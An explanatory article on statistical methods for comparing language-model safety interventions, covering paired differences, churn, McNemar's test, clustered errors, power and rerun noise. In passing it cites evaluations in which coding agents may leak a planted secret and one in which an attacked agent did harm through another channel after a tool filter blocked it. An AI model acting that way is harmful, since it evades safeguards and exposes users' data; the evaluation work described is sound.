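# Paired-difference analysis and per-item scatter plots for comparing safety interventions

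## What does comparing the same items before and after show that two averages do not?

Paired-difference analysis compares two conditions by measuring the same subjects under both and studying how each subject changed. For example, a doctor testing a cholesterol drug can measure 100 patients, treat them for six months and measure them again. Subtracting each patient's first reading from the second removes the effect of whatever stays fixed about that patient, such as inherited risk, and leaves the change. People who evaluate AI systems can do the same with a language model by running it on a fixed set of test cases, changing it in some way meant to make it safer, and running it on the same cases again.

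Many published results report only two averages, one for each run. If 20% of answers were unsafe before the change and 16% after, a reader learns that unsafe answers became rarer overall, but not whether the change fixed a few bad cases and left everything else alone or fixed many and broke nearly as many others.

### Items, judges and unsafe rates

An *item* is one test case that the model receives both before and after the change. It can be a prompt, a question, or a task for an agent (a model that acts through software tools). A *safety method* is any change meant to make the model behave more safely, such as further training, a system prompt (standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message), or steering (altering the model's internal activity while it runs).

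A *judge* decides whether each answer was unsafe. It can be a person, a second language model or an ordinary program. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses programs as judges. It gives coding agents engineering tasks that contain a hazard, and one kind of check tests whether a planted secret reached an outside receiver.

An item's *unsafe rate* is the share of the model's answers to it that the judge labels unsafe. If the evaluator samples only one answer per item, each item's rate is 0 or 1. A benchmark's unsafe rate is the average of its items' rates.

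In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested a model on the same 200 harmful prompts before and after retraining. They retrained VibeThinker-3B, a small open model built for reasoning, by trying random changes to its weights and moving towards those that scored better on safety and helpfulness. They drew eight answers to each prompt from each version, so a prompt's unsafe rate was always a multiple of one eighth. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged the answers. The average unsafe rate fell from 15.4% to 9.9% for complete responses, including the model's visible reasoning, and from 16.6% to 10.4% for final answers alone.

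An unsafe rate depends on the judge that scores the responses, and rewording the judge's instructions can change it substantially. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested 12 wordings of the instructions on a single judge model. The harmful-response rate of one tested model, DeepSeek V3, ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the wording. An evaluator who rewords the instructions between the before and after runs could easily produce a larger apparent effect than most safety methods do.

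Two runs give paired data only if the model receives the same items in both, and matching labels do not guarantee that. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) describes a planned experiment in which the system received an altered code repository in one arm and the original in the other. Jarmak treated the pairing as invalid because the tasks differed even though their labels matched.

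### The paired difference and its mean

Write $b_i$ for the unsafe rate of item $i$ before the safety method and $a_i$ for its unsafe rate after. The *paired difference* is

$$d_i = a_i - b_i.$$

The paired difference is always after minus before, so a negative value means that the item became safer. An item that drew four unsafe answers out of eight before the method and one out of eight after it has a paired difference of 1/8 − 4/8, or −0.375. Latif and colleagues use the same sign convention and report their improvement as −5.5 percentage points. In papers that score correct answers, a negative difference means that the item got worse.

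Averaging the paired differences over all $N$ items gives the *aggregate change*:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i \;=\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} b_i.$$

The average of the per-item differences equals the average after minus the average before. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) defines the comparison of two models this way, question by question. The equality follows from rearranging a sum, so pairing never changes the overall difference. But pairing also gives the evaluator $N$ separate differences, which cannot be reconstructed from the two averages.

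The information that two averages lose is easiest to see when the mean change is split in two, as Reynolds (2026) does in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*. One part is the total size of the improvements divided by $N$, and the other is the total size of the deteriorations divided by $N$. The aggregate change is the difference between the two parts. Their sum is the average absolute change, which *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) introduced as *instability*.

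Reynolds constructs two sets of 100 items. In the first, no item changes, while in the second, 50 items improve by 0.20 and 50 get worse by 0.20. The aggregate change is zero in both sets, but instability is 0 in the first and 0.20 in the second. A similar pattern appears in data from *The Illusion of Robustness*, which measured how irrelevant text in the prompt affects models' scores. Across 32 comparisons from that work, Reynolds reports a median net change of 0.0068, ignoring direction, and a median instability of 0.0678. Individual items moved about ten times as much as the averages did, though part of this is the variation that appears whenever a model answers the same question twice.

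### Four outcomes for each item

When each item has one verdict before and one after, it has four possible histories. It can go from unsafe to safe (*repaired*, $d_i = -1$), go from safe to unsafe (*regressed*, $d_i = +1$), stay unsafe, or stay safe (both $d_i = 0$). The *churn* is the share of all items that are either repaired or regressed. Researchers who study model updates sort items the same way by correct and incorrect answers. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls an item that goes from correct to incorrect a negative flip, which corresponds to a regressed item, and defines the negative flip rate as the share of all items that flip in that direction.

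Suppose an evaluator gives a model 500 harmful prompts. The model answers 100 of them unsafely before the safety method is applied and 80 afterwards, so the unsafe rate falls from 20% to 16%. Here are two ways this could happen.

| | Unsafe after | Safe after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe before** | Always unsafe: 80 in case A, 30 in case B | Repaired: 20 in case A, 70 in case B | 100 |
| **Safe before** | Regressed: 0 in case A, 50 in case B | Always safe: 400 in case A, 350 in case B | 400 |
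| **Total** | 80 | 420 | 500 |

In case A the method repaired 20 prompts and disturbed nothing else. In case B it repaired 70 and broke 50. The aggregate change is (0 − 20)/500 in case A and (50 − 70)/500 in case B, which is −4 percentage points both times. Churn is 20/500, or 4%, in case A and 120/500, or 24%, in case B. After the method in case B, 50 of the 80 prompts with unsafe answers are prompts that the model had previously handled safely. (Whether a net change of 20 prompts exceeds what chance would produce is a further question, and the answer differs between the two cases.)

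The two averages determine the table's row and column totals but leave one number inside it free. If $r$ prompts regressed, then $r + 20$ were repaired, $80 - r$ were unsafe both times and $400 - r$ were safe both times. None of these counts can be negative, so $r$ can be anything from 0 to 80, and churn can be anywhere from 4% to 36%. Case A is at the bottom of that range and case B is somewhat above the middle.

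Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, derives bounds of this type for experiments on people. Each person gets only one option, such as the old or new version of a website, or one of two training programmes for jobseekers. Because nobody is observed under both, even unlimited data generally can't determine how many people were made worse off, and an average effect of zero can hide a sizeable group who were. The problem is much easier for evaluators of language models, who can give both versions the same prompts and count those on which the new version does worse. The count still needs care, because rerunning an unchanged model also flips some verdicts.

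Researchers have found items moving in both directions behind a single average. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which examines models shrunk to run on cheaper hardware, reports an extreme example similar to case B. One shrunken model scored exactly the same as the original on a 198-question multiple-choice test, but it got 34 questions (17.17%) wrong that the original had answered correctly, and another 34 right that the original had missed. The paper singles out this case because it was the worst, and notes that an exact tie can easily arise by chance with so few questions.

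*What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) compared commercial models with their replacements, running each item 50 times on each model to separate lasting changes from noise. In the six comparisons where the average improved, the replacement did reliably worse on between 4.4% and 8.3% of items. A better average can therefore coexist with real regressions, but because the study tested correctness, it does not show how often safety methods cause them.

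### Why a regression may count for more than a repair

Treating cases A and B as equally good assumes that one repaired prompt offsets one regressed prompt. Suppose a regression does $w$ times as much harm as a repair does good. Case A has no regressions, so it is worth 20 repairs for any $w$. Case B is worth $70 - 50w$, which is 20 at $w = 1$ and −30 at $w = 2$. It reaches zero at $w = 1.4$, so even a modest asymmetry can make case B a net loss.

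New failures probably do somewhat more harm than the same number of fixes prevents, because people adapt to the failures they know about. A company that has found its model unreliable on questions about medication may have put a filter or a human reviewer on that topic, but a new failure on another topic would have no such protection. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) make this argument for AI systems that advise human decision-makers in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*. Users learn where the system goes wrong and stop trusting it there, so an update that raises its accuracy but moves its errors can make the human and the system together perform worse. Bansal and colleagues propose a training objective that penalises new errors in particular. New failures also matter for misuse, since someone who wants harmful help needs only one prompt that works and can reuse it.

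Unsafe answers also differ in severity, which a yes-or-no verdict does not record. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) graded the actions of agents under attack on a severity scale. One defence, a filter on the agent's tools, reduced the rate of successful attacks to zero, but one episode (2% of the total) still reached level L4 because the agent did the harm through another channel. A yes-or-no verdict can also miss improvements. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) ran older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. In three of the families, misbehaviour clearly became less severe, but the results were too uncertain to show whether it became more or less frequent. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) found that a training method centred on the safety of the model's output shifted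 answers from more severe to less severe harm.

In the 500-prompt example, either case could be the better outcome, depending on severity. If the 70 repaired prompts in case B asked for help with weapons and the 50 regressed ones drew mild insults, case B is much better. An evaluator has to read the repaired and regressed prompts to judge their severity, and the two averages do not identify those prompts.

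Paired differences cannot distinguish a prompt that gets an unsafe answer both times from one that gets a safe answer both times, because both have a difference of zero. Case A has 80 prompts that stay unsafe, and case B has 30. Reynolds adds a third constructed set in which nothing changes but ten of the 100 items have a high expected loss both before and after. Every statistic based on change is zero for that set. An analysis of differences should therefore also report the unsafe rate after the method is applied.

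### When the average is enough

Item-level detail is irrelevant to a decision if only total expected harm matters, every unsafe answer does the same harm, and prompts appear in the benchmark in about the same proportions as in use. A service worried about a large volume of mildly abusive text might be in this position. Total harm is then proportional to the average unsafe rate, so the service has no reason to prefer case A or case B. Both prevent 20 unsafe answers in every 500, although case B does so through 70 repairs and 50 regressions.

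## Is the average change larger than chance would produce?

In the 500-prompt example, the unsafe rate falls by 4 percentage points in both cases. But those prompts are a sample of the harmful requests people could make, and another 500 would have produced a somewhat different change. This *item-sampling noise* can make a useless safety method look helpful.

Whether the noise matters depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. An evaluator who cares only about these 500 prompts can ignore how they were chosen and need only allow for variation in the model's answers between runs. Most claims about safety methods concern untested prompts, so the usual tests treat the items as a random sample from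 a population. Real benchmarks are rarely random samples, and even a strong test result is no evidence about requests unlike those in the benchmark.

### Paired and unpaired standard errors

The *standard error* of an average measures how much it would typically vary from one sample of items to the next. Miller gives two formulas for the standard error of a difference between two averages. The unpaired formula treats the two runs as if they had used separate sets of items:

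$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(a) + \mathrm{Var}(b)}{N}}.$$

Here $\mathrm{Var}(b)$ and $\mathrm{Var}(a)$ are the variances of the items' unsafe rates before and after the method. The paired formula uses the per-item differences, whose mean is $\bar d$:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(d)}{N}}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(d) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(d_i - \bar d)^2.$$

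Because $d_i = a_i - b_i$, the variances are related by

$$\mathrm{Var}(d) = \mathrm{Var}(a) + \mathrm{Var}(b) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(a,b).$$

The covariance is positive when items with high unsafe rates before the method also tend to have high rates after it. The larger the covariance, the more pairing shrinks the standard error.

With one verdict per item, an unsafe rate of $p$ gives a variance of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.16 before the method and 0.1344 after it. Their sum is 0.2944, so the unpaired standard error is $\sqrt{0.2944/500}$, or 2.4 points, in both cases. The covariance is the share of prompts with unsafe answers both times, minus the product of the two unsafe rates. This is 0.16 − 0.032 = 0.128 in case A and 0.06 − 0.032 = 0.028 in case B.

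| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance | 0.128 | 0.028 |
| Variance of the paired differences | 0.0384 | 0.2384 |
| Unpaired standard error | 2.4 points | 2.4 points |
| Paired standard error | 0.9 points | 2.2 points |
| 95% interval for the change (paired) | −5.7 to −2.3 points | −8.3 to +0.3 points |

The intervals extend 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed −4 points. Case A's interval excludes zero by a wide margin, while case B's just includes it.

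Pairing reduces the standard error only when the two versions of the model tend to give unsafe answers to the same prompts. Miller shows that the covariance comes entirely from the items' underlying rates, because the random parts of the two versions' answers are unrelated. If the 100 prompts that were unsafe before and the 80 that were unsafe after were unrelated, about 16 would be in both groups by chance. The overlap is 80 prompts in case A and 30 in case B. With an overlap below 16, the covariance would be negative and the paired standard error would exceed the unpaired one, reaching 2.7 points if no prompt were unsafe both times. The evaluator should still use the paired standard error in that case, because the unpaired one would be too small.

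In practice the overlap is usually substantial. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) reanalysed 40 comparisons among five open models on public benchmarks. A paired test needed fewer questions than an unpaired one in all 40, by a median factor of 2.15. The models were mostly from different developers. A model and a lightly modified copy of itself should overlap more, although case B shows that they don't always.

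### McNemar's test for yes-or-no verdicts

When every item has one verdict before and one after, the standard paired test is the one psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947.

1. Count the repaired items, $n_-$, and the regressed items, $n_+$. Their sum, $m$, is the number of changed items.
2. Assume as the *null hypothesis* that the method makes no difference to the population's unsafe rate. Repairs and regressions are then equally likely, so each changed item is like a fair coin toss.
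3. Work out how uneven the observed split is. Under the null hypothesis $n_-$ has mean $m/2$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{m}/2$, which gives

$$z = \frac{n_- - n_+}{\sqrt{n_- + n_+}}.$$

4. Find the *p-value*, which is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, researchers call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

In case A, all 20 changed prompts moved from unsafe to safe. The chance of 20 coin tosses all landing the same way is $2 \times (1/2)^{20}$, so p is about 0.000002. In case B, $z = 20/\sqrt{120} = 1.83$ and p is about 0.07. An unpaired test would give p = 0.10 in both cases and miss the clear result in case A.

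The data in case B are compatible with an 8-point improvement and with a very slight deterioration, so a p-value of 0.07 does not show that the method did nothing.

Unchanged items do not enter the formula. If an evaluator added 10,000 prompts that both versions answer safely, $z$ would stay the same while the aggregate change shrank from 4 points to 0.2. A large benchmark can therefore contain little evidence. *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (2026) compared two memory systems for chatbots on 1,985 questions. The systems agreed on 1,473, so the test used only the other 512.

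With fewer than six changed items, no split can be significant at the 0.05 level. If five items change and all five improve, the exact p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) has a typical example. With a different prompt, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rejected 18 of 20 flawed problems instead of 15. Four items improved and one got worse, so the p-value was 0.38 and the gain was not significant.

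### Exact, mid-p and continuity-corrected versions

The formula for $z$ relies on a normal approximation to the coin-toss distribution. The *exact* version adds up the coin-toss probabilities themselves. Writing $k$ for the smaller of the two counts,

$$p_{\text{exact}} = 2\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{m}{j}\frac{1}{2^m}.$$

(If the counts are equal, p is 1.) The *mid-p* version subtracts the probability of the observed split, $\binom{m}{k}/2^m$, from this value. The *continuity-corrected* version uses the normal approximation but subtracts one from the gap between the counts before dividing by $\sqrt{m}$.

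*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains the exact test with a made-up comparison in which a new method fixes eight of 20 tasks and breaks one. Here are the p-values for that example and for cases A and B.

| Version | 8 fixed, 1 broken | Case A: 20 to 0 | Case B: 70 to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.020 | 0.000008 | 0.068 |
| Exact | 0.039 | 0.000002 | 0.082 |
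| Mid-p | 0.021 | 0.000001 | 0.069 |
| Continuity-corrected | 0.046 | 0.00002 | 0.083 |

Textbooks have traditionally recommended the exact version for small samples because its false-positive rate can never exceed the chosen 5%. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated error rates for 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The false-positive rate averaged only 2.0% for the exact test and 1.9% for the corrected test, so both miss many real effects. The mid-p version averaged 3.5% and did not exceed 5% in any scenario, although no theorem guarantees this. The plain normal approximation exceeded 5% in 29% of scenarios, but its highest rate was only 5.37%. Fagerland and colleagues advise against ever using the exact or corrected versions.

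The choice matters less when more items change. In Kotawala's simulations with 500 items, the exact and corrected versions detected a real difference about 76% of the time, compared with 79% for the others. Papers still use both the corrected version (*Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, 2026) and the exact one (the study of chatbot memory).

Mid-p seems the best default for comparing safety methods. A conservative test is less likely to claim an effect that isn't real, but it also misses more real effects, so an evaluator who uses one to check whether a method made the model worse will let more harmful methods through. The evaluator should also pick a version of the test before seeing the data, because the choice can determine whether p falls below 0.05. Kotawala found a gap of 0.46 points between two models on a 10,042-question benchmark, for which the normal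 approximation gives p = 0.049 and the exact test gives 0.054.

### Tests for graded scores

If the evaluator draws several answers per item, or the judge grades severity, the paired differences can take many values and McNemar's test no longer applies. Several other tests do, but they have different null hypotheses.

The null hypothesis of the *paired t-test* is that the population mean difference is zero. The test divides the sample mean difference by its paired standard error and compares the result with a t distribution with $N-1$ degrees of freedom. It is reliable when the sample mean difference is approximately normally distributed, which is usually a reasonable assumption with several hundred items unless a few huge differences dominate.

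For the *Wilcoxon signed-rank test*, the evaluator drops the items with no change, ranks the rest by the size of their change, and adds up the ranks of the items that improved. The p-value shows how unusual that total would be under the null hypothesis that the differences are symmetric around zero, meaning that a change of any given size is equally likely to go either way. Because the test uses ranks instead of the raw sizes, a very large change has little more influence than a fairly large one.

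The *sign-flip permutation test* has the same null hypothesis of symmetry but uses the actual sizes of the differences. A computer flips the sign of each difference at random, recalculates the mean, and repeats this several thousand times. The p-value is the share of these means that are at least as far from zero as the observed mean. For yes-or-no verdicts, the test is the same as McNemar's exact test, apart from simulation error.

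The *paired bootstrap* draws $N$ items at random from the benchmark, with replacement, and calculates their mean difference. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the means form an interval, and Kotawala's version of the test rejects a population mean of zero if the interval excludes zero. Each item's before and after scores must stay together, because resampling the two runs separately would reproduce the unpaired standard error.

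These tests can give very different results. Suppose a safety method changes 18 items. Two go from always unsafe to always safe, a difference of −1 each, and 16 get worse by one eighth. The mean change is zero, so the t-test and the sign-flip test both give p = 1. The Wilcoxon test gives p = 0.02, because most of the items got worse. Both results are correct. If total harm matters, the method made no difference, and the mean is the right quantity to test. An evaluator who reports a drop in the average unsafe rate should support it with the t-test or the bootstrap, and should not read a significant Wilcoxon result as evidence that the average changed.

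A pair can also be one model's scores under two conditions, rather than one item's. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* used the Wilcoxon test to compare seven models' scores on ordinary maths problems with their scores on problems containing irrelevant statements. All seven did worse on the altered problems, and p was 0.016, the lowest two-sided value that seven pairs can give.

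### Items that share a template or source

The tests so far assume that the items are independent. Many benchmarks violate this assumption because they include many prompts built from one template or several questions about one passage. Suppose that the 500 prompts consist of ten from each of 50 templates, and that the 20 repaired prompts in case A are all the variants of two templates. The evaluator has then seen only two independent improvements. Two coin tosses land the same way half the time, so the exact p-value rises from 0.000002 to 0.5.

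*Clustered standard errors* correct for this. Miller's version for paired differences adds up the deviations within each cluster $c$ before squaring them:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(d_i - \bar d)\Big)^2}.$$

If the items in a cluster move together, their deviations add up and the standard error grows. In the two-template example, the standard error rises from 0.9 to 2.8 points, so the 4-point improvement is no longer significant.

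Miller reports that correcting for clustering roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but raised it by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test. Those figures are for one model's average score. Paired differences can be less clustered, because a passage's difficulty cancels out when it is the same for both versions.

Paired differences can still be correlated within clusters of related questions. For clusters of average size $s$ and a within-cluster correlation of $\rho$, this multiplies the variance of the average difference by about $1 + (s-1)\rho$. Kotawala measured the correlation within the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark of 12,032 questions. The median across nine pairs of models was only 0.001, but one pair had a correlation of 0.036. With about 859 questions per subject, that multiplied the variance by 31.5.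 The number of questions needed to detect that pair's gap rose from 432 to 13,621, mainly because the gap came from particular subjects. A safety method that works on one category of harm and does little elsewhere would probably produce the same pattern.

Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are few clusters. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 100 maths problems from a benchmark built on templates. A model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when all 100 came from ten. Intervals built by resampling whole templates should contain the true score 95% of the time, but with ten templates they did so only 85% of the time. With 40 coding tasks from two repositories, the figure was 53%. Qiu achieved coverage between 93% and 98% by instead estimating the within-cluster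 correlation from other evaluation data and widening the ordinary interval accordingly. These results also concern single scores, but the problem is the same for differences, because a few clusters give little information about how much clusters vary.

### Small benchmarks

Agent tasks are expensive to build and run, so some safety evaluations have only a few dozen items. With so few items, the t-test and the bootstrap can give badly misleading results. If each of 20 tasks gets the same verdict before and after the intervention, every paired difference is zero, so the standard error is zero and the 95% interval runs from zero to zero. The bootstrap gives the same interval because it can only resample zeros.

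Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated pairs of models answering 3, 10, 30 or 100 shared questions and checked how often each kind of interval contained the true difference. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation for averages of many independent values.) With few questions, the normal-theory and bootstrap intervals contained the true difference much less often than they should have.

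They recommend a Bayesian interval that accounts for the pairing. A computer draws thousands of candidate values for the two models' true success rates and for the correlation between their answers. It weights each candidate by how well it predicts the observed verdicts, and the interval is the middle 95% of the weighted differences between the two rates. Under the prior, all success rates are equally likely and positive correlations are more likely than negative ones. A simpler alternative, which they also consider reasonable, ignores the pairing and estimates each model's rate separately, but it gives wider intervals.

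The main simulations give the Bayesian method some advantage, because their data came from the prior it assumes. Bowyer and colleagues also tried mismatched priors and found that its coverage was generally still at least as good as the normal approximation's. The advice looks sound for intervals. For a yes-or-no decision about whether anything changed, the mid-p McNemar test also avoids the normal approximation and is easier to explain.

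### Comparing several safety methods

Developers often try several system prompts or training recipes on the same items, and each extra test is another chance of a false positive. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models and tested all six pairs at the 5% level. At least one pair differed significantly in 19% of the simulations. The *Bonferroni correction*, which multiplies every p-value by the number of tests, cut this to 4%. Someone who tries ten system prompts and gets p = 0.02 for the best one should report a corrected value of 0.2. *Holm's correction* multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. It gives the same protection as Bonferroni and rejects at least as many null hypotheses.

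Mandujano Reyes proposes starting with one joint model of all the scores:

$$s_{i,m} = \mu + \alpha_m + \delta_i + \gamma_{i,m}.$$

The score of model $m$ on item $i$ is the sum of an overall mean, a model effect $\alpha_m$, an item effect shared by all models, and noise. For safety methods, each $m$ would be one version of the model, including the unmodified one. An F-test (repeated-measures analysis of variance) checks whether all the $\alpha_m$ are zero, and the evaluator compares individual pairs of versions only if the test rejects that hypothesis. With two versions, F is the square of the paired t statistic, so the F-test extends the paired t-test to more than two versions. For yes-or-no verdicts, Mandujano Reyes suggests confirming the result with the rank-based Friedman test.

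The item effect $\delta_i$ preserves the pairing. On 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions and six small open models, the F-test gave p = 0.0005 with the item effect and p = 0.013 without it. Among the 15 pairs of models, five differed significantly before correction and three after. A cluster term can be added to the item term but cannot replace it. When Mandujano Reyes included only subject categories, the standard error for comparing two models was 0.0157, close to the unpaired value. Adding the item term reduced it to 0.0130.

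### How many items are enough

*Power* is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size. In case B, suppose that the population splits 70 to 50, so that 58.3% of changed items are repairs. With 500 prompts, the power is about 45%. An evaluator who repeated the experiment with fresh prompts would fail to reach significance more often than not, even though the method works.

To find how many changed items would give 80% power, let $\pi$ be the share of repairs among them. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power:

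$$m = \frac{\big(1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}\big)^2}{(\pi - 0.5)^2}.$$

With $\pi = 0.583$, this gives about 280 changed items. Since 24% of the prompts in case B change, the evaluator needs 280/0.24, or about 1,170 prompts.

Kotawala gives an equivalent formula in terms of all the items. For an aggregate change of $\delta$,

$$N = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(d)}{\delta^2}.$$

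With a variance of 0.2384 and a change of 0.04, this also comes to about 1,170 prompts. For case A it comes to only about 190, because the variance is 0.0384. About seven or eight of those 190 prompts would change, which is too few for the normal approximation, and an exact calculation gives a number closer to 200. An unpaired comparison would need about 1,440 prompts per version in either case. Detecting the same 4-point improvement can therefore take 200 prompts or more than 1,000, depending on churn, so the evaluator needs a pilot run to estimate it.

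Some common calculators return the sample size for an unpaired comparison, and users may multiply it by one minus the correlation to account for pairing. Kotawala shows that with three of five formulas and tools, this gives about half the number of items the benchmark needs. For success rates of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, it gives 515 items instead of 1,028.

The other shortcut is to plan for the smallest change that would count as significant. The study of chatbot memory reports that its test can detect a lead of 2.2 points on 1,985 questions when a quarter of the verdicts differ. That is the smallest observed lead that reaches significance. If the true lead were 2.2 points, the observed lead would fall below that threshold about half the time. The true lead would have to be about 3.1 points for the test to have 80% power.

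### How the differences are spread over the items

All of these tests reduce the paired differences to one or two summary numbers, and very different sets of differences can produce the same numbers. Suppose another safety method, scored over many answers per prompt, reduces the unsafe rate by 0.53 on 250 prompts and raises it by 0.45 on the other 250. As in case B, the mean change is −4 points and the standard error is 2.2 points, so the paired t-test gives practically the same result, even though this method changed the results on every prompt and the method in case B changed them on only a quarter.

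McNemar's test has the same limitation. It gives z = 0 and p = 1 whether a method repaired 60 prompts and broke 60 others or repaired one and broke another.

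## How many items would change if nothing had been done to the model?

In case B, 120 of the 500 prompts got a different verdict after the safety method was applied. Some of those verdicts might have changed anyway. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same prompt safely once and unsafely the next time. This variation is called *answer noise*. An evaluator can measure its effect by running the unmodified model twice and treating the second run as if it came after a safety method. The churn between the two runs is called the *rerun floor*.

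### How often an item disagrees with itself

Let $p$ be a prompt's true unsafe rate, the share of unsafe answers the model would give over a very large number of attempts. Two single answers disagree if the first is unsafe and the second safe, or the other way round, so

$$P(\text{disagree}) = p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p).$$

If a prompt has probability $p$ of getting an unsafe response, two independent runs of the same model disagree on it with probability $2p(1-p)$. This is zero for a prompt the model always handles the same way, 18% at $p = 0.1$, 42% at 0.3 and 50% at 0.5. The expected rerun floor is the average of this probability over all items, so the benchmark's overall unsafe rate does not determine it. With an overall unsafe rate of 20%, the floor is zero if a fifth of the items are always unsafe and the rest always safe, but 32% if every item has an unsafe rate of 20%.

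Noise alone could produce all the churn in case B. Suppose 270 of the prompts have an unsafe rate of one third and the other 230 never get an unsafe answer. Each run then contains 90 unsafe answers on average, and the verdict differs between two runs of an unchanged model on an average of 270 × 4/9 = 120 prompts. About 60 of those look repaired and 60 look regressed. The split in case B was 70 to 50, which is not far from even (hence the p-value of 0.07). Noise would almost never produce the result in case A, which had 20 repairs and no regressions.

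Noise also mislabels real changes. If a method lowers a prompt's unsafe rate from 0.5 to 0.3, comparing one answer from before with one from after shows a repair 35% of the time, no change 50% of the time, and a regression 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% of the time. A list of regressed prompts can therefore include prompts that the method made safer.

Churn can fall below the floor when a method works very well. If a method eliminated every unsafe answer in the 270-prompt example, about 90 prompts would change verdict, all from unsafe to safe. Churn would be 18%, against a floor of 24%. The evaluator should therefore compare repairs and regressions with the floor separately. In this example, the floor is 60 repairs and 60 regressions, while the method produces 90 repairs and no regressions.

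### Regression to the mean

People who test a safety method often start with the prompts that the model failed and ask how many the method fixed. If 1,000 prompts all have an unsafe rate of 0.3 and the method does nothing, the first run gives about 300 unsafe answers. On the second run, about 210 of those 300 prompts (70%) get a safe answer, so the method seems to have fixed them. An evaluator who looks only at the failures will miss the 210 or so prompts that went from safe to unsafe. The apparent improvement is an example of *regression to the mean*, in which items selected for an extreme score usually score less extremely the next time because luck contributed to the first score.

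Drawing several answers per item weakens the effect but does not remove it. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared two versions of Meta's Llama model on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, with ten answers to each. The newer version did clearly better on 163 of the questions that the older one rarely got right, and clearly worse on none of them. It did clearly worse on 105 of the questions that the older one usually got right, and clearly better on none of them. Part of this is unavoidable, since a score near zero has little room to fall. Cacioli accepts that regression to the mean contributes, but points out that it should not favour one subject over another. The Llama update lowered scores in physics, while an update to Alibaba's Qwen model lowered them in law.

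Researchers can fix this by choosing the failed prompts with one run of the unmodified model and measuring their baseline score with a second run. In the 1,000-prompt example, the baseline for the 300 failures would then be about 30% unsafe instead of 100%, and the apparent repair would disappear.

### How much safety verdicts vary

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) has the best direct measurements for safety. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters each answered 876 harmful prompts at four temperatures, with five random seeds per temperature, for 20 settings in all. (*Temperature* controls how random the choice of words is. At zero, the model always picks the most likely next word.) A judge model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label across the 20 settings. Even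 at a fixed temperature, labels changed between seeds for 5% to 12% of prompts at temperature 0 and 13% to 24% at temperature 1.

These percentages are higher than the share of prompts that would change label between two runs, because Larsen counts a prompt if even one of its labels differs from the others. A prompt with an unsafe rate of 0.1 gives conflicting verdicts 41% of the time over five answers, but only 18% of the time over two. Three labels also allow more disagreement than two. On average over the four models, 24.9% of prompts changed label across the 20 settings when Larsen used three labels. This fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial compliance as unsafe and to 11.4% when Larsen counted it as safe.

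The noise was concentrated in requests whose harmfulness is debatable. A prompt counted as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 labels agreed, and 89% of the 112 copyright-related prompts were unstable, compared with none of the 15 prompts about self-harm. A benchmark with many borderline requests will have a high noise floor, so an evaluator should not use a floor measured on a different benchmark.

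Other work has also found stable averages but unstable items. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that prompts that looked safe in shallow testing often failed intermittently when the model answered them repeatedly. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, a retest of two commercial models gave rejection rates consistent with the first run, but on one set of 18 problems, the two runs' verdicts matched on only 11 for Anthropic's Opus 5 and 15 for Google's Gemini.

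### Why answers change at temperature zero

In practice, setting the temperature to zero usually doesn't remove all the randomness. Servers process requests in batches, and the makeup of a batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round intermediate results, a different order gives a slightly different total. When two candidate words are almost tied, that difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then follows from that word.

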